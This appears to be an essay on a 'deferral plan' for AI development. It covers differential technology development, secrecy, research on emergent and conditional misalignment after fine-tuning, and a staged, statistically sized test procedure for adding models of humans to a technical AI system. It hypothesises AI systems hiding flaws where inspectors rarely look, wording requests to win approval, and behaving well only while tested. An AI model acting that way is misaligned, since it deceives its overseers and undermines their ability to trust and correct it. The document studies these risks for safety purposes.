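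*Differential technology development*, a later working paper, bases its version of the principle on the relative timing of technologies. It cites governments' existing preference for low-emission technologies. In a revised version, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues suggest that the idea could guide regulation, government and philanthropic research funding, and corporate social responsibility measures. They consider it especially promising for AI and synthetic biology.

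For the deferral plan, this means judging each task by how far it moves both dates. Suppose dangerous systems are four years away and reliable monitoring devices are five, which leaves a year without protection. A project that brings the devices a year closer and dangerous systems three months closer reduces the unprotected period to three months. A project that brings both a year closer leaves the gap at a year and gives everyone less time to prepare.

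Verified software and devices for checking compliance with an agreement do best by this standard among the candidates for a decisive task. Molecular manufacturing does badly because it might make chips far cheaper. A theorem prover could do well or badly, depending on whether its operators use it to prove that a monitoring device is secure or to find faster learning algorithms.

The same tools can speed up AI development or do other useful work. Researchers have also applied AlphaEvolve to homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve helped a model find workable solutions to a power-grid problem in more than 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent, and that AlphaEvolve improved safety measures for leading AI models. Any of these would be a better use of a restricted system than a faster training kernel, but operators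 would have to turn down the kernel work even when it was easier and more profitable.

Bostrom acknowledged that choosing tasks well is difficult. Choosing them well also offers no lasting solution where protection is much harder to build than the weapon. If nobody can make a dangerous AI system safe after someone has built it, protective technology can only help prevent people from building one.

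### Withholding results

A developer can also keep its most dangerous results secret. Bostrom illustrated why this is difficult with the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Szilard could not persuade many colleagues to stop publishing without explaining the danger, which spread the idea. Others could also discover it independently, so Bostrom considered secrecy a stopgap at best.

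In spring 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. In the first weeks the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and the hard part became patching them fast enough. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that, by the time Anthropic released Mythos Preview's successor, sceptics were already pointing to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. Such a head start helps only if defenders can use it within weeks or months.

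Publishing a method shortens the head start further. Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve in May 2025. *Autopoiesis* (2026), a paper on running language models efficiently, cites the open-source tool OpenEvolve and Meta's system for writing kernels, both from 2025. Selling access to a tool also spreads the gains, even if the seller keeps the method secret. Google Cloud advertises AlphaEvolve with customer testimonials.

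Under the deferral plan, the developer could publish its tests for human models and its estimate of the safety tax while keeping its training code secret. Auditors would still need to see the code, and any of them might leak it. Secrecy seems worth the trouble for a result that could bring dangerous systems many months closer, but hardly for a kernel that would bring them a day and a half closer.

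### Noticing the loss in time

Before the phase begins, the developer should write down how fast it expects rivals to progress without the phase. If it expects them to gain 15 points a year on a capability index and they gain 22 in the first year, they are progressing about 1.5 times as fast as expected. That alone does not show that the phase sped them up, because their own AI tools might have done so. The developer should also check whether rivals are using its chips, methods or former employees, and whether progress is fastest where they use them.

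Cunningham and colleagues list other measurements that AI companies could share without much risk, including how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing, or both. If most say computing is what they lack, any result that makes computing cheaper deserves extra caution.

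Missed deadlines are also a warning that the restricted phase may be using up time. If the decisive task takes six months longer than planned while the field moves 1.5 times as fast, the task has to delay rivals by a further three months to compensate.

These signs all appear only after some of the damage is done. Suppose a developer finds after one year that the field has been moving 1.5 times as fast as before, so six months have been lost. The decisive task needs another year and is now likely to delay rivals by only nine months. If stopping would return the field to its old speed, continuing loses six more months and gains nine, so the developer should continue, even though the phase as a whole will lose three months. If the results are already public and the field would stay fast anyway, stopping saves even less time. The most important decision is therefore whether to release each result,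 and the developer has to make it before any of these measurements exist.

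## Adding models of humans afterwards

Even after the readiness tests go well, the system still knows very little about people. To move on to value alignment, the developer can train the existing system on data about people, connect it to a separate system that models people, or build a new system and retire the old one. The choice depends largely on how much of the safety evidence from the restricted phase would still apply.

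### Three routes

The most direct way to add models of humans is to train the existing system further. The developer keeps its measurements of technical skill and its record of what the system does when it could take extra computers or resist interruption. That record is unusually good evidence, because a system that cannot model its testers can hardly fake good behavior for them. But it only covers behavior before the new training, which could change how the system acts.

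Once the system models humans, the developer can no longer rely on any evidence that depended on its ignorance of them, including the independent audit of its designs. Overseers also can no longer use the simple rule that any thought about people is a warning sign.

Adding models of humans may also make an existing flaw dangerous. Suppose the system has always requested more computing time than its jobs need, and engineers have always cut the requests. Once it understands them, it can word its requests so that the engineers approve. If Christiano was right that something is deeply wrong with such a system, the developer would discover it at this point.

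If a developer connects the technical system to a separate one that models humans, the technical system stays unchanged. Earlier tests of it still apply as long as it receives the same kind of input, and the developer can disconnect the system that models humans. In 2021 Garrabrant imagined a similar division of labour, in which well-intentioned aliens break a social problem into pieces and ask humans only about social facts.

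However, the earlier tests do not show whether the combination is safe. The part that models people could choose problems whose solutions would give it power and send each one to the technical system as a harmless-looking equation. The combination is also only as well aligned as the part that models people, which may be much less capable than the system it directs.

The developer could design a new system to model humans from the start. It would keep its tests, its tools for reading a system's reasoning and its staff's experience, but it would have no evidence about how the new system behaves. The new system might do anything that a capable system with human models can do, including behaving well only while people are testing it. One reason not to retire the old system immediately is that it could still check the new system's technical work, because it does not model what would please the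 developer.

Joining the two systems seems the best first step because it is the easiest to reverse. But it requires an aligned system that models people, and building one is the problem the developer postponed.

### Very well or not at all

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant advised modelling humans very well or not at all, and choosing early. Their other arguments suggest why a partial model could be worse than either. For example, a system can exploit an inspector if it knows only that they never look behind a certain panel, but it needs to know far more about the inspector to work out what they would want it to do about a crack there. A system may therefore be able to fool people well before it has a good understanding of their values.

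Under the deferral plan, developers first build a system that does not model humans at all, then add models of humans later. By then they have spent years on a design that may accept only quantities and equations, learn only from automatic scores, and organise its knowledge around concepts unrelated to people. These restrictions help prevent the system from modelling humans in the first phase, but they also make it harder for the system to learn human values later.

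Some experimental evidence suggests that leaving material out of the training data can make a model harder to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on a fixed amount of clean web text. They added text from 4chan, an internet forum notorious for abuse, in amounts ranging up to a quarter of the total. They then tried to make the models less toxic by steering, which means shifting a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes.

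| Training text | Toxicity without steering | With weak steering | With strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10 per cent from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic at first but much easier to correct. With weak steering, it became less toxic than the model trained without 4chan text did with strong steering, and it lost less of its general ability to predict text. The benefit shrank when more than 10 per cent of the training text came from 4chan.

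Li and colleagues think that a network's representation of a rare concept overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, so intervening on the rare one also affects the others. In a toy network, the overlap fell sharply as data on the rare concept became more common. Human preferences might overlap with unrelated concepts in the same way in a system whose training data included them only by accident.

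That extrapolates far from a result about toxicity in models with about a billion parameters, all trained on an enormous amount of human writing. The researchers also did not give the clean models the missing text later, which a developer would do in the transition. The experiment is a reason for the developer to test whether the old system is a good base before committing to it, but not a reason to assume it is a bad one.

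### How later training changes earlier behaviour

If the developer trains the old system further, the training may change its behavior in areas it was not meant to affect. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. Models that they trained on secure code did not show it.

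The effect can be large. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports results for three models, one fine-tuned on narrow medical data, one on financial data and one on sports data. Each model gave 1,344 answers, eight to each of 168 questions outside its subject. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8 per cent for the medical model, 34.5 per cent for the financial model and 27.3 per cent for the sports model.

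Later work found that the misaligned behaviour can appear only in certain contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

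The same researchers took models that had learned to write insecure code and tried to repair them with further training on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The repaired GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When asked to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time, about ten times the rate without that instruction. An unmodified GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

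Dubiński and colleagues also returned to a comparison from 2025, in which models trained on users' requests for insecure code for teaching purposes had seemed safe. But when the researchers worded the test questions like requests for teaching material, GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time.

In the largest comparison so far, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls hardly changed. They excluded test items on the subject of the fine-tuning, since a model trained to give bad medical advice will naturally give more of it.

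If a model misbehaves at rate *r* before training and *r*′ afterwards, the score is

(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

This is the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. A rise from 60 to 77 per cent scores 0.425.

Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The researchers trained small add-ons to each model, but in Qwen3.8-27B these left an important part of most layers untouched, so its low score may be less reassuring than it looks. Ministral-3-14B lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its score may reflect incompetence.

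Averages also hid differences between types of behaviour. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.079 overall but 0.425 on deception. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most earlier studies had used, yet their score for discrimination rose by 0.18. A developer who tracks only an overall score during the transition could miss the behaviour that is most important to detect.

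The state of the model before fine-tuning seems to matter too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow training to partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Changing the learning schedule did not clearly help.

Models can also recover suppressed knowledge when they are trained on unrelated material. O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology. Models that had learned the unwanted biology and then had it suppressed quickly recovered it, but the filtered models still lacked it.

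A developer who suppressed a system's human models should therefore expect them to return early in the transition, perhaps all at once. A system that never had them would probably learn them more slowly, which would give testers time to notice changes but make training more expensive. Human models are harder to filter out than facts about viruses, however, so the learning may not be slower in practice.

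None of these experiments tests a capable system that lacks models of humans, because every system in them had already learned from human writing. One explanation of emergent misalignment is that narrow training strengthens a villainous character that the model can already imitate. A system never trained on text about people would have no such character to strengthen, so it might not show the effect until it had been trained on enough of that text to form one.

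Some practical lessons probably carry over anyway, though the percentages do not. Training on one subject can change behaviour in others, so testers should look well outside the new material. They should also vary the setting, since good behaviour on standard questions may not extend to questions that resemble the training data. These lessons concern how networks generalise, and nothing suggests that the risk is confined to chatbots.

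### Keeping in practice

If the restricted phase lasted several years, there might be nobody left with recent experience of teaching human values to a leading system. The people who knew how to collect feedback and recognise its typical errors would have changed jobs, so the developer would attempt its hardest training run with a team that had little practice.

Supporters of postponement can reply that researchers could keep studying value learning in smaller systems, which the restriction does not cover. Research on emergent misalignment suggests that they would learn a lot. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.236 and one with 32 billion scored 0.197, so a laboratory with modest computers could have found the effect in either model.

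This answers most of the worry about lost skill, provided the smaller projects keep their funding and their best people. It does not show how the developer's own system will react. If scores for eight fairly similar models can range from almost zero to more than half, good results on a small model are weak evidence about a much larger one with a different design.

### A staged procedure

The developer can reduce these risks by adding knowledge of people in stages. Training begins only after the readiness tests, and starts with a small system. The large system goes through a stage only if the small one has passed it, and the developer still runs every test on the large system.

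| Stage | What the system learns about people | What testers look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How quickly people react to alarms and read gauges | Changes in unrelated technical work |
| 2 | Which faults inspectors tend to miss | Flaws in places where inspectors rarely look |
| 3 | Ordinary language and instructions | Flattery, false reports, and obedience to the letter of an order |
| 4 | Preferences, relationships and institutions | Deception, manipulation and attempts to gain power |

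At each stage, the developer also trains a control copy on the same amount of new material that contains nothing about people, such as corrosion measurements. If both copies get worse, further training is probably the cause, but if only the copy trained on material about people gets worse, that material is the likely cause. Testers should report each kind of behaviour separately.

Before each stage, engineers store a complete copy of the system where the running version cannot reach it. They should also restore that copy once and repeat the earlier tests, because an untested backup may not work. Restoring the copy after a stage removes the new training, but it does not undo the leak of a secret that the system has already sent to someone.

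One named person, who does not report to the project's managers, has the authority to stop the work. A failed test halts the work automatically, and it can resume only with that person's signature. Otherwise a manager facing a deadline could dismiss the failure as a fault in the test.

Adding models of humans step by step means deliberately building systems that half understand people, which is what Kumar and Garrabrant warned against. The developer should therefore use the intermediate versions only within the test programme until the last stage is over.

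### One stage in numbers

In stage 2, a system that designs pressure vessels might learn from maintenance records that inspectors often miss cracks on the underside of a vessel. If its objective were to produce designs that pass inspection cheaply, it could then put the weak welds there.

Testers give the system 3,000 different design problems, in each of which a weak weld underneath would save money. A simulator with no information about inspectors checks every weld. The system passes if none of the designs has a hidden weak weld. If it passes, the same rule that applies to auditing documents gives 95 per cent confidence that the system hides weak welds in at most 3/3,000, or one in a thousand, of its designs for such problems.

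The threshold is strict enough that a system that hides a weak weld once in 10,000 designs would still fail the test about one time in four. If testers allow one bad design, they need about 4,750 problems to rule out the same failure rate as the strict test.

The test is weaker if the system can retake it. Suppose the developer retrains the system after each failed test without fixing anything, and the true failure rate stays at one in a thousand. The chance that the system passes at least once in five attempts is more than one in five. A developer who plans to allow five attempts should use about 4,600 problems in each to keep that chance below 5 per cent.

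The problems also have to be substantially different from one another. In the study of medical, financial and sports data, each model gave 1,344 answers to only 168 questions. If bad behaviour depends on the question, finding none in any of those answers would have shown only that fewer than about 1.8 per cent of such questions provoke it.

Rare settings need separate tests. Suppose the system hides weak welds only when an order arrives in the format of the old maintenance records, and then only 5 per cent of the time. If 30 of the 3,000 problems use that format, the test will miss the behaviour about one time in five, and if none do, the test will always miss it. Giving each of ten formats its own 3,000-problem test would take 30,000 problems.

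Whether one in a thousand is good enough depends on the harm. A factory that builds 200,000 vessels a year could still get almost 200 with hidden weak welds. For an act that could kill millions of people, a developer might want to rule out a rate of one in a million, which takes about three million clean runs in every setting that matters. The developer would then also have to rely on reading the system's reasoning.

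Running more tests does not help if the system can recognise a test and behave well until the test ends. This becomes more likely with every stage, as the system learns more about the people testing it. The developer should therefore test the system's aims most thoroughly before stage 1, then repeat those tests at every later stage with less confidence in a clean result.
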